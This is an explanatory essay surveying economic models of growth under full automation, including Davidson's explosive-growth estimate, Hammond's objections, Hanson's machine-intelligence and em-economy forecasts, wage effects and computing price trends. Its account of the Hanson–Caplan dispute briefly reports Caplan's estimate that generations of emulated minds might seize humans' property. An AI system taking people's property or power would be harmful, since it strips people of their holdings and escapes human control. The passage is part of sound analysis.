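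Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the transition. Workers' savings help to pay for the machines that replace them, so very rapid automation can lower wages and reduce the savings that fund it. The economy reaches "breakaway" when the savings from capital and machine labour alone can pay for further automation. More automation can bring the economy closer to breakaway even when it lowers output, if it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of machines. The result assumes a fixed saving rate for each kind of income, but owners might well save at a different rate as they became enormously rich.

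### Adding better technology

In the AK model, improving technology raises the growth rate itself because it raises output per dollar of capital. If technology improves by 1% a year and a machine worker still costs $100,000, growth starts at about 5% and reaches 11% after 50 years and 21% after a century. If a machine worker costs $30,000, growth passes 30% after about 50 years. Growth keeps rising but output stays finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion.

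None of this requires AI to do any research, but the direction of invention would probably change. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on making capital more productive once workers are no longer the scarce input, which adds directly to the acceleration. They also find that people would save enough for the acceleration to continue unless they became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

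Davidson adds the feedback from output to technology that Kremer and Roodman use to explain past acceleration. He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition, but it would become accumulable again if an economy could use its output to build more machine workers. Doubling capital, labour and technology together more than doubles output, and these increasing returns can make growth accelerate.

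Increasing returns have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson's condition for this is easiest to see by following a 1% improvement in technology:

- Today, capital has an exponent of about 0.4 in production. The improvement raises output, people invest part of the gain, and capital eventually rises by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.7%. If capital has the same exponent in research, research input rises by 0.4 × 1.7, or 0.7%.
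- Using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Davidson calculates that research input must rise by 3% to keep technology growing at the same rate. The feedback is far too weak.
- If machines do all the work in production and research, and land accounts for the remaining 10%, the exponent is 0.9. Capital then rises by 10% and research input by 9%, three times what is needed, so growth accelerates.

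The break-even exponent is 0.75 if research and production are both automated and the returns to research stay as they were when people did it.

Davidson admits that the evidence for such models is limited. He cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another after about 10,000 BC. Ranking them by initial population gives the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500, as the theory predicts. But there are only five regions, and Eurasia's lead may instead be due to better plants and animals to domesticate. Modern data can't test the argument directly, because extra output has not led to more workers in rich countries for well over a century.

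### Davidson's probability for this century

Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the current rate, and no large economy has come close to sustaining it. China averaged 9.5% between 1979 and 2018 while catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that growth has risen above its previous range before. In Roodman's data, it first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The earliest of these figures depends on very uncertain population estimates, but the increase since 1400 is enough to support his argument.

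Davidson also considers what to believe if no growth model deserves much trust. Nobody fully understands why growth rose greatly in the past, or why it has been steady in the leading economies for over a century. He calls this the "ignorance story" and concludes that we shouldn't rule out another large increase. To rule one out, we would have to reject every theory that predicts such an increase, and we don't know enough to do that. The argument is sound but limited, since it gives no date and allows stagnation just as easily. Without major progress in AI, Davidson expects growth to slow as population growth slows.

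In his conclusion, he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report, he gives an overall probability of about 30%, so the 10% is best read as a lower bound.

The first factor is more dated than the second. Davidson chose it in 2021, when the estimates he cited for human-level AI by 2080 ranged from about 15% to 70%. Trammell and Korinek, in their September 2025 revision, report that the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for AI that can do any intellectual task at human level is 2033. Explosive growth would also need machines for physical work. But if those followed within a few decades, the first factor would be close to one, and Davidson's second factor alone would put the probability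 above a third.

### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that the AK model is a poor basis for such forecasts, which follow trivially from its assumption that the exponent on capital is exactly one. If the exponent is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually end growth unless technology improves, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time.

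Economists made this complaint about AK models long before anyone applied them to AI. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 version, people still do the work, and capital avoids diminishing returns because firms learn better methods as they use more of it. This requires the learning to offset the diminishing returns exactly. Robert Solow remarked that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck", as Davidson reports. Davidson makes the same complaint about steady growth, since most models that explain a constant growth rate instead of assuming it also need some parameter to have exactly the right value.

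The exponent of one is better justified with machine workers, because it follows from constant returns to scale, which ordinary growth models already assume. It doesn't depend on learning happening to balance diminishing returns. But an economy cannot copy its land and natural resources, so the true exponent is probably a little below one.

Whether the exponent on capital is exactly 1 or slightly less determines whether growth can continue forever, but it makes little difference in the first few decades. If the exponent is 0.95 in the economy with $30,000 machines and fixed technology, capital initially grows by about 15% a year. It still grows by 9.5% a year after expanding a thousandfold, and it would stop growing only after expanding more than a trillionfold. Physical limits would surely matter before then.

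If technology keeps improving, growth continues in the long run even with a fixed resource. The long-run growth rate is then the rate of technical progress divided by the resource's share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. Full automation would then raise capital's share from 33% to 95%. With technical progress of 1% a year, this would raise long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. Hanson's growth model with machine intelligence also works this way.

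The 20% figure depends on the resource share. If the share were 10%, long-run growth would be 10%, and if it were 2%, growth would be 50%. The share could also rise as machines multiplied and resources became scarcer relative to them. And the economy would approach its long-run rate very slowly, so the price of machines would matter more to people alive at the time than the long-run formula. With $100,000 machines, capital growth would start near 4% and take about 75 years to reach 10%. With $10,000 machines, it would start near 38% and fall slowly towards 20%.

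Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper Hammond also criticises, answer the knife-edge objection by pointing to the returns to research. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling research input eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32. If research input grows in step with capital, technology adds 0.32 to capital's exponent. The total exponent then exceeds one whenever capital's exponent in production is above 0.68, which leaves a wide margin for land and other fixed inputs.

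Hammond doubts that this estimate would hold if the number of AI researchers increased hugely, and expects the return to fall towards zero. Nobody has data on research at that scale, so the doubt is reasonable. He also argues that increasing returns in one firm don't necessarily mean increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza don't necessarily help with those.

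His comparison with Qatar is weaker. He says an almost unlimited supply of migrants has pushed down what each additional worker there produces. This happens when labour grows faster than the other inputs to production. In the AK model, the economy builds equipment along with the machine workers, so output per machine need not fall.

Even if Hammond is right that the returns to research fade, production would still have constant or nearly constant returns, which are enough for a long period of fast growth if machines are cheap. Hammond expects AI to bring a temporary and possibly dramatic speed-up, though he finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30%. The knife-edge argument justifies doubts about infinite output and permanent acceleration, but it doesn't show that a speed-up would be small or short.

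### Why wages could rise or fall

Trammell and Korinek's 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* concludes that full automation of production would "dramatically raise the growth rate" and lower the labour share. They consider both results robust, although the first requires that machines can reproduce reasonably fast. They are much less sure about wages. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, so they could rise or fall if output grows very fast while the labour share drops sharply.

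In the worked example, a worker's wage falls from $66,700 before automation to about $36,700 once a $100,000 machine can do the same job, or to $17,000 if the machine costs $10,000. Wages fall partly because machines compete with workers, and partly because owners shift capital into robots, which leaves each worker with $50,000 or $5,000 of equipment, respectively, instead of $300,000. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of technical change labour-depleting. After the fall, adding more machines no longer affects wages. General technical progress of 1% a year would raise them, but with $100,000 machines they would take about 60 years to return to $66,700. If robots improved more than three times as fast as technology in general, wages would keep falling.

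Other assumptions lead to rising wages. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain from specialising, although workers in some occupations may lose. Similarly, when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, abundant capital makes human work more valuable. Wages then rise quickly even as the labour share falls towards zero.

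Scarce land weakens this effect. As machines multiply, each machine and each person has less land and other resources to work with. If people and machines are perfect substitutes and only machines improve, wages fall towards zero. If they are imperfect substitutes and the land share is 5%, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between them is below 20, which would require people to have only a modest advantage in some kinds of work.

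People may also keep an advantage simply because customers want a person. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. Cars and motorboats took over most of the work of horses and sailing boats, but total spending on horses and sailing boats has not fallen close to zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory cannot predict what such old-fashioned services will be worth.

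## Hanson's growth model with machine intelligence

The machine workers in the last section had a fixed price. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson assumes that they get cheaper every year, as computers do, and gets growth of 45% a year. Most of his other assumptions are cautious. When he announced a first version on a mailing list in September 1998, a reader suggested making technology respond to growth. Hanson replied that he had avoided such models so that nobody could accuse him of rigging the result.

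### How the model works

Output is

Y = A L^a K^b M^c

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, and K is all other capital, including education and training. A is the general level of technology. Labour can come from people (H) or from machines that can do a person's job (U):

L = H + U

Both kinds of machine cost P per unit, and P falls steadily. Anyone who buys a computer therefore loses money as its price drops, and it has to earn enough each year to cover this loss as well as interest:

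yearly earnings = (r − gP) × P

Here r is the interest rate and gP is the growth rate of the price, which is negative. If prices halve every two years, gP is −34.7%. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine has to earn almost 40% of its price each year. To replace a worker who earns $60,000, an investor can pay at most $151,000 for a machine, compared with $1.2 million for one that never lost value. While machine workers cost more than this, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they cost less, investors build them until a worker's wage equals the yearly cost of a machine.

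To find the growth rate, start from growth of Y = gA + a × growth of L + b × growth of K + c × growth of M. While people do all the work, L grows at the rate of the human population, gH. If the interest rate is constant, K grows as fast as output, g. Computers get cheaper, so investors accept lower earnings from each one, and their number grows faster than output, at g − gP. Putting these together gives

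g = (gA + a gH − c gP) / (1 − b − c)

where gA is the growth rate of general technology. Because gP is negative, falling computer prices add to growth. The denominator is less than one because higher output also pays for more capital and computers, which raise output again.

Once investors build machine workers, labour grows as fast as computers do. The same formula then applies with a set to zero and c replaced by a + c.

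### From 4.3% to 45%

Hanson sets a to 0.25, b to 0.5 and c to 0.02. Labour's exponent is far below the usual two-thirds partly because he counts education and training as capital. He assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years.

- Before machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years.
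- After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months.

These are continuous rates, so 45% means that output rises by 57% over a full year.

Almost all of the increase comes from falling computer prices. They account for nine-tenths of the numerator in the second calculation, and the smaller denominator magnifies their effect. If computers never got cheaper, machine workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. Long-run growth in Hanson's model depends on how fast the cost of a machine worker falls, whereas growth in the last section depended on how high that cost was.

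The difference arises because Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77. The missing 0.23 could represent land, which Trammell and Korinek include explicitly in a simplified version of the model. Without a fixed input, growth would keep accelerating, as in the AK model with improving technology.

When Hanson raises all three exponents by 20%, and slows general technological progress so that growth before automation stays the same, output doubles in less than six months. The higher exponents still leave 0.076 for fixed inputs, more than the share of natural resources in today's economy. His main estimate is therefore cautious, since it leaves fixed inputs an even larger share.

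Hanson also argued that growth this fast was less far-fetched than it looked. He pointed to his extrapolation of historical growth, whose median forecast was that around 2025 the economy would start doubling every one or two years, which has not happened.

### Human-only jobs, learning and gradual automation

If customers still want a person for some services, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This assumes that human services take a constant share of income. If their share rose as other things became abundant, growth would slow further.

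In another version, Hanson lets technology improve with experience. General technology rises with a power φ of all past output, and computer prices fall with a power ψ of past computer use. The growth rate becomes

g = a gH / (1 − b − φ − c/(1 − ψ))

Hanson sets φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89, which reproduces the old doubling time of 16 years. If machines then take over a small share of human work, so that a falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. In the main model, the same change only shortens it to 14 years. If a falls to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative and no steady growth rate exists, so growth keeps accelerating.

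This calculation is weak evidence about the real economy. Its denominator starts at about 0.09 and drops to about 0.006, so tiny errors in the exponents would change the answer greatly. Hanson chose φ and ψ to match past growth rather than measuring how fast people learn from experience. The calculation does show why he could call his main model conservative.

The main model also assumes that computers become equally good at every human job at once. To make automation gradual, Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers in each. Computers do the jobs where this advantage is small, and take over more as they get cheaper. A worker's wage equals the yearly cost of a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the job that computers are just about to take. Growth speeds up at least as much as in the main model, but more gradually.

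The shift from human workers to machines could still be quick. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. Hanson calculates that machines would go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year, and in just under six years if it grew by 3%. But he has no data to support the factor of three. With a factor of 100 and growth of 22%, the change would take ten years.

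The last version of the model separates hardware, which gets cheaper fast, from software and human training, which don't. Hanson finds the same pattern of faster growth and falling wages.

### Why wages fall while owners get rich

Once machine workers are common, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. The number of machines grows by 80% a year but output grows by only 45%, so output per worker, counting both people and machines, keeps falling. Hanson compares this to Malthus's theory, in which the population grows until each person has very little. Wages could fall below what people need to live if machines cost less than that to keep running.

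This result depends on machine workers getting steadily cheaper. Trammell and Korinek describe a variant in which equipment improves but robots do not. Wages then stagnate instead of falling, and growth rises less. With Hanson's numbers, if ordinary computers keep getting cheaper but machine workers stay at a fixed price, growth reaches 7.4% a year.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also ties wages to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, but finds that total wages end up no lower than before AI. A small group of workers could set up a zone without AI and go on producing as they used to. They would earn at least their old wages, so in a competitive economy nobody would have to accept less. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, since it would have to compete for them with the AI economy. Hanson's fixed inputs are such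 resources, which is why wages can fall in his model but not in Restrepo's.

In Hanson's model, someone who keeps a constant fraction of the world's capital earns capital income that grows as fast as output, about ninetyfold in ten years, while wages fall by 97%. If a worker starts with $60,000 in wages and $1,000 in capital income and keeps a constant fraction of all capital, their total income falls to about $20,000 after five years, regains its old level after nine, and then rises very quickly. But to keep that fraction, the worker would have to reinvest as much as other owners do, which would be hard on $20,000 a year. People without capital would have only their falling wages.

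Demand for human services would change this. If human services keep an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with output per person. Wages might first fall to a fifth of their old level, but at the growth rate in that version they would recover in under six years.

Hanson later restated the conclusion for the long run in a conversation with economist Bryan Caplan. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Caplan writes that they agree that people will continue to live well above subsistence, but machines will vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep running.

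### Interest rates, construction and wear

Hanson assumes that the interest rate is constant whenever growth is steady, but it could not be the same before and after the transition. In his June 1998 essay on investment, he puts the return investors demand at about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. By that rule, the interest rate would rise from about 6% to about 46%. If it stayed at 6%, investors would want so much capital that keeping up with 45% growth would require investing more than four times the economy's output. At 46%, they would have to invest about 75% of output, up from 39% before the transition. That is possible, but it leaves only a quarter of output for consumption.

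The economy also could not reach 45% annual growth at once. At a 6% return, other capital is worth nearly nine years of output. Even if people put almost half of output into it, this capital would at first grow by less than 6% a year. If they invested 75% of output from the first day, the economy would start out growing by about 15% a year, and growth would take about 16 years to reach 30%. Hanson's formula leaves out this period because it compares two steady states.

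His assumption that capital appears instantly also leaves out the cost of waiting. At a 46% return, a factory that takes three years to build must be worth four times what investors put in at the start. Investors would avoid slow projects and build less. A fixed delay would lower the level of output without changing the long-run growth rate in the formula, but a delay that grew as construction firms became overloaded would also slow growth.

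Leaving out wear on capital matters less. If capital wears out at 5% a year, owners need a correspondingly higher return, but the long-run growth rate stays the same and the share of output they have to invest barely changes. In the AK model of the last section, by contrast, the rate of wear is subtracted directly from the growth rate.

### Has computing kept getting cheaper?

Since nearly all the extra growth comes from falling prices, the assumption that they halve every two years deserves the closest check. This is how the growth rate after automation changes with it:

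| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth after automation | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 52% | 16 months |
| 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| 2.5 years | 37% | 23 months |
| 5 years | 21% | 3.4 years |
| 10 years | 12% | 5.5 years |
| Never | 4.3% | 16 years |

Hanson's assumption has held up well over the long run. In data for 2006 to 2021, the research group Epoch AI found that the computing performance a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years for graphics processors (GPUs) in general, and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. More recently, it found that for AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

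These figures use the maximum speed on a chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find that performance doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years and launch prices doubled every five years. Together these rates imply that performance per dollar doubled every 2 to 2.5 years. But memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so memory per dollar took roughly ten years to double. For work that depends mainly on memory, the 10-year row of the table may be more accurate.

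Computing became more expensive in 2026. Between January and October, the rent for Nvidia's H200 chips rose by 160% and for its newer B200 chips by 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes an earlier rise to a surge in demand for AI models such as Claude. Memory is also scarce, and contract prices for conventional memory chips rose by more than 90% in the first quarter alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that many of Nvidia's AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027.

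One year of shortages doesn't overturn a two-decade trend. Hanson's P is the cost of making computers, and Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so prices can rise without chips becoming harder to make. The shortage is more of a problem for his assumption of instant production. Demand for AI pushed up rents because manufacturers could not expand fast enough, and in his model the number of machines would have to double about every ten months.

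Chip prices may also be the wrong measure, because better software lets the same chip do more work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the cost of all machine labour fell that fast, output in Hanson's model would double every three to five months. Such a rapid decline probably couldn't last for decades, and it applies only to work that software can do.

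Much work also requires a body, and a robot's motors, metal and batteries don't get cheaper as fast as computer chips do. If such hardware made up half the cost of machine labour and its price stayed constant, growth after automation would be 26% instead of 45%.

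## Why an economy of emulated minds might double every month

Hanson's 2001 model has output doubling every 18 months. His best-known forecast, in *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), has the economy doubling about once a month in a world where computer models of human brains do almost all the work. This forecast depends less on falling computer prices and more on how quickly factories can build things.

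### What an em is and what it would take to make one

An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record the location and type of every part of every neuron. They would then combine the scan with models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a fast computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the em would behave as the original person would, with the same memories, habits and skills. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson called this the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century, because engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

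Ems require cheap computers, good scans and accurate cell models. If cheap computers come last, ems will start out expensive and get cheaper over the years, so people will see the change coming. If cell models come last, ems could become common with little warning, because cheap computers and good scanners will already exist. In 2008 Hanson expected computers and scans to be ready within a few decades but thought cell models might take longer, which would make a sudden transition more likely.

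The first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer could train one em for a job and then make a million copies of the trained em. The number of ems could grow as fast as factories made computers to run them.

### Where the figure of one month comes from

Hanson bases part of his case on extrapolation from past eras. In the 2008 essay, he uses it to predict a doubling time of a week to a month. He starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which has not been observed; starting from 15 years would give three weeks to three months. In the book, he calls this method "only a weak clue".

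In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, but that the extra machines are of little use without extra workers. Factories that also made workers would remove this limit, as in the AK model from growth theory. But the model doesn't determine how fast the economy would then grow. In the earlier example with $100,000 machine workers, it grew only 4% a year.

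The monthly figure therefore depends heavily on how long machines take to produce their own equivalent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the book's estimate for machine shops and factories, and Caplan's Econlib review (2016) quotes the book's figures for 3D printers. Some of these printers can make about half of their own parts in three days, so the time needed to make a whole printer depends on how long the other half would take.

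| Evidence in *The Age of Em* | Time to reproduce or double |
|---|---|
| 3D printer, if the other half is equally fast | 1 week |
| 3D printer, if the other half takes ten times as long | 5 weeks |
| Machine shops and factories | 1 to 3 months |
| Older designs for self-replicating systems | 6 to 12 months |
| Extrapolation from past eras | 1 week to 1 month |
| Hanson's working figure | 1 month |

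Hanson's choice is near the fast end of the manufacturing evidence. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimate that a typical machine shop or industrial park takes months to a year to replicate itself. A machine shop also buys steel, electricity and computer chips from other industries, which must expand too. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labour.

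For the economy as a whole, the gap is larger. An economy that reinvested all its output would need to produce about $8.30 a year from each dollar of capital to double every month, even if nothing wore out. In the earlier worked example, a dollar of capital yields 33 cents a year today and $1.70 with $10,000 machine workers. Hanson expects ems to put up modular buildings quickly and use less durable equipment, and they would not need houses or offices built for human bodies. These changes would help, but the yield would have to rise about 25-fold from today's level.

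In 2008 Hanson wrote that the ability to make and retire machine workers as needed could by itself easily double or quadruple growth rates, so the economy would double every four to eight years. He attributed the rest of the speedup he predicted to cheaper computers and faster innovation.

### Speed, wages and cities

Ems could think much faster than people, but Hanson doesn't expect their speed to increase growth much. Running an em twice as fast takes about twice the computing power and so costs about twice as much, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. One em at a thousand times human speed therefore costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed, and does about as much work.

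This rule fails for very slow ems, because storing a mind costs the same at any speed. Once storage is the main cost, slowing down further saves little. Grace reports that Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed is one ten-billionth of human speed, slow enough that an em running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

Hanson expects most working ems to run at roughly a thousand times human speed, because jobs change as the economy grows and an em's training should stay useful for a whole career. At that speed, an em experiences 83 years in a month, so a career fits within one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubled only once a year, a much lower speed would be enough.

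Speed also makes distance more of a problem. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, an em at this speed reacts in a ten-thousandth, during which light travels 30 kilometres. Two ems up to 15 kilometres apart can therefore meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. They don't need to commute within that distance, so traffic no longer limits the size of a city. But an hour's flight between cities would feel like six weeks. Long-distance trade also becomes less attractive, because an investor whose money is tied up for a month in goods at sea could have doubled it elsewhere. Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few hot, dense cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half the volume.

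As in the 2001 model, wages fall towards the cost of running a machine worker. Hanson estimates that once ems from about 1,000 people compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Even so, total wages make up a larger share of income than they do today. By contrast, the labour share falls in Trammell and Korinek's models because Trammell and Korinek count machine workers' earnings as capital income.

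Ordinary people would have to live on their investments, whose value Hanson expects to rise quickly even as their share of all wealth shrinks.

### Em numbers, lived time and output

The number of ems is a poor guide to the size of the economy. Suppose a computer can run either a thousand ems at human speed or one em a thousand times as fast. Either way, the ems would experience the same total time and produce the same amount of desk work. Many ems would also be copies that exist only for a single task, and at a thousand times human speed, a task that feels like an hour takes 3.6 seconds. Retired ems running slowly would add to the population while doing no work and experiencing very little time.

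A better measure of the workforce is the number of ems multiplied by their speed. In the book's chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects this product to grow faster than output, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Output per hour of em experience would then fall, as output per worker does in his 2001 model.

A typical em would experience slower economic growth than people do now. If the economy doubles every month and a month feels like 83 years to an em, the economy grows by about 0.8% per year of the em's experience.

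The value of such growth is also unclear. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what ems would produce, Hanson replied in the comments that they would mostly make what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. A thousandfold rise in output would then consist mainly of more ems and the hardware to run them. People who own shares in this economy could buy much more computing, but perhaps not much more land. The measured growth rate would therefore depend heavily on which prices statisticians used to adjust for inflation.

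Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two. He assumes it will go through about as many doublings as earlier eras did, and the industrial economy has had about ten so far. Ten to twenty monthly doublings would take 10 to 20 months, which would feel like 800 to 1,700 years to a typical em. Caplan argues that fitting this much history into such a short period would endanger human property owners. He estimates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing people's property, the chance in a single calendar year would be around 40%.

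### The dispute with Caplan

Caplan calls monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. He grants that the 3D printer argument has superficial appeal, but says that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, and that zoning rules alone might be enough to slow it. Ems would presumably start in the country with the friendliest laws, but even there, regulation tends to obstruct technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations could run short. And if ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace.

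He also argues that because almost all fantastic claims are false, we should start by giving monthly doubling a probability near zero, and he finds Hanson's evidence far too weak to raise it much. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. In a later summary on Econlib, he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. He suspects that Caplan would also have given manned flight a very low probability in 1850. Obstacles probably delayed farming and industry, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation may delay ems too, and his book is about what happens afterwards. He thinks the incentive to remove the obstacles would be strong, because a city or nation that did so might quickly dominate the world.

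Caplan pointed out in a reply on Econlib that manned flight already existed in 1850. More importantly, he argued that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because larger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He gave ems a 1% chance of arriving within a century. Even if they did arrive, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree. He thought Hanson was applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed to handle.

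The rejoinder is stronger than the original objection because a fixed delay holds back a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. Suppose a new factory needs a permit that takes six months. During the wait, output would grow by about 2% in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but 64-fold in one that would otherwise double every month. Past accelerations give no evidence that an economy can work around such delays, since even the industrial economy takes many years to double. An em inspector running at a thousand times human speed could do six months of continuous paperwork in about four hours, but could not speed up a human court or make concrete harden faster.

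Caplan's probability is much harder to defend. By Hanson's figures, industry grew about 60 times as fast as farming, so a large jump in growth has happened at least once. Bottlenecks are also a better argument against monthly doubling than against growth of 15% a year, which Caplan would also find amazing. Hanson claims less certainty than Caplan suggests. He uses one month as a working figure, and Slate Star Codex quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall.

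### Would ems quickly invent something better?

Other critics find the book too conservative. They expect ems to end the em era within hours by developing human-level AI of the usual kind. In their scenario, a million top researchers run at a million times human speed and finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Hanson answers in another post on Overcoming Bias that each researcher would cost at least a million times as much to run as an em at human speed. Together they would use as much hardware as a trillion ordinary ems, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

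Hanson also expects diminishing gains from adding researchers. Most innovation comes from outside formal research, and he says that, where people have measured it, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers. Four times as many researchers would then make only twice as much progress. If progress were proportional to research effort, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and he sees little sign of that.

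Diminishing gains alone would not keep the em era from ending quickly. The critics multiply research effort by a hundred billion. Even if progress grows only with the square root of effort, it would speed up about 316,000 times, and three centuries of research would take about eight hours. The cost of the hardware is therefore the more important part of Hanson's answer.

How long ems would have before other AI caught up also depends on how advanced that AI was when ems arrived. AI experts told Hanson informally that their fields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implies that the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Hanson assumes three centuries, in which the economy would double 20 times at its present pace. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months if the economy doubled every month. Slate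 Star Codex objected in 2016 that Hanson was setting aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years.

The surveys have proved more accurate. AI systems that are not copies of any brain have advanced far faster than Hanson estimated, while brain emulation remains at an early stage. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each connection responds to signals or changes with learning, which an emulation would need to reproduce.

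### Which conclusions carry over to other AI

Hanson's later forecasts depend less on ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a passage in which he expects a transition within the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations, perhaps in "more alien forms". In a more recent post, *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that once AI can replace almost all human labour, human wages should fall to the cost of running the AI, because the number of AIs can grow so fast.

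The case for faster growth also applies to other kinds of AI, because it requires only a machine that can replace almost all workers and that factories can make quickly. The extrapolation from past eras doesn't depend on ems, and factories take the same time to reproduce themselves whatever software runs the machines.

Much of the social detail depends on the minds being human-like. Other AI systems have no natural human speed, so it is unclear what a subjective century would mean for them, and they need not have careers or retire. Communication delays would still give fast AI systems a reason to be close together, but the 15-kilometre figure comes from human reaction times. The forecast that the era would last a year or two is also in doubt if other AI comes first, because Hanson's calculation from AI progress assumes that ems have the economy to themselves for a while. Caplan thinks ems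 and other AI would differ only modestly anyway, because employers would choose to copy the most robot-like people.

How suddenly growth speeds up may depend most on the kind of AI. In the 2008 essay, Hanson pictures his ranking of jobs by human advantage as a landscape, and machine ability as a rising sea. Ems would have nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so many jobs would lie at almost the same height, and a small fall in the cost of ems would let them take over all of those jobs. AI with more uneven abilities would take over some jobs early and leave others to people for years. Caplan's warning about crucial tasks that machines do badly applies more strongly to such AI than to ems, since an accurate em can do any mental work that its original could.

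## How fast factories and robots could reproduce themselves

Hanson's evidence on machine shops and 3D printers leaves out the other industries that supply them. Government statistics on what each industry buys from the others make it possible to estimate a doubling time for a whole economy.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything it makes. For example, an economy might have one kind of machine and two industries. In a year, a machine can either make 60 tonnes of steel or turn 20 tonnes of steel into one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and labour is free.

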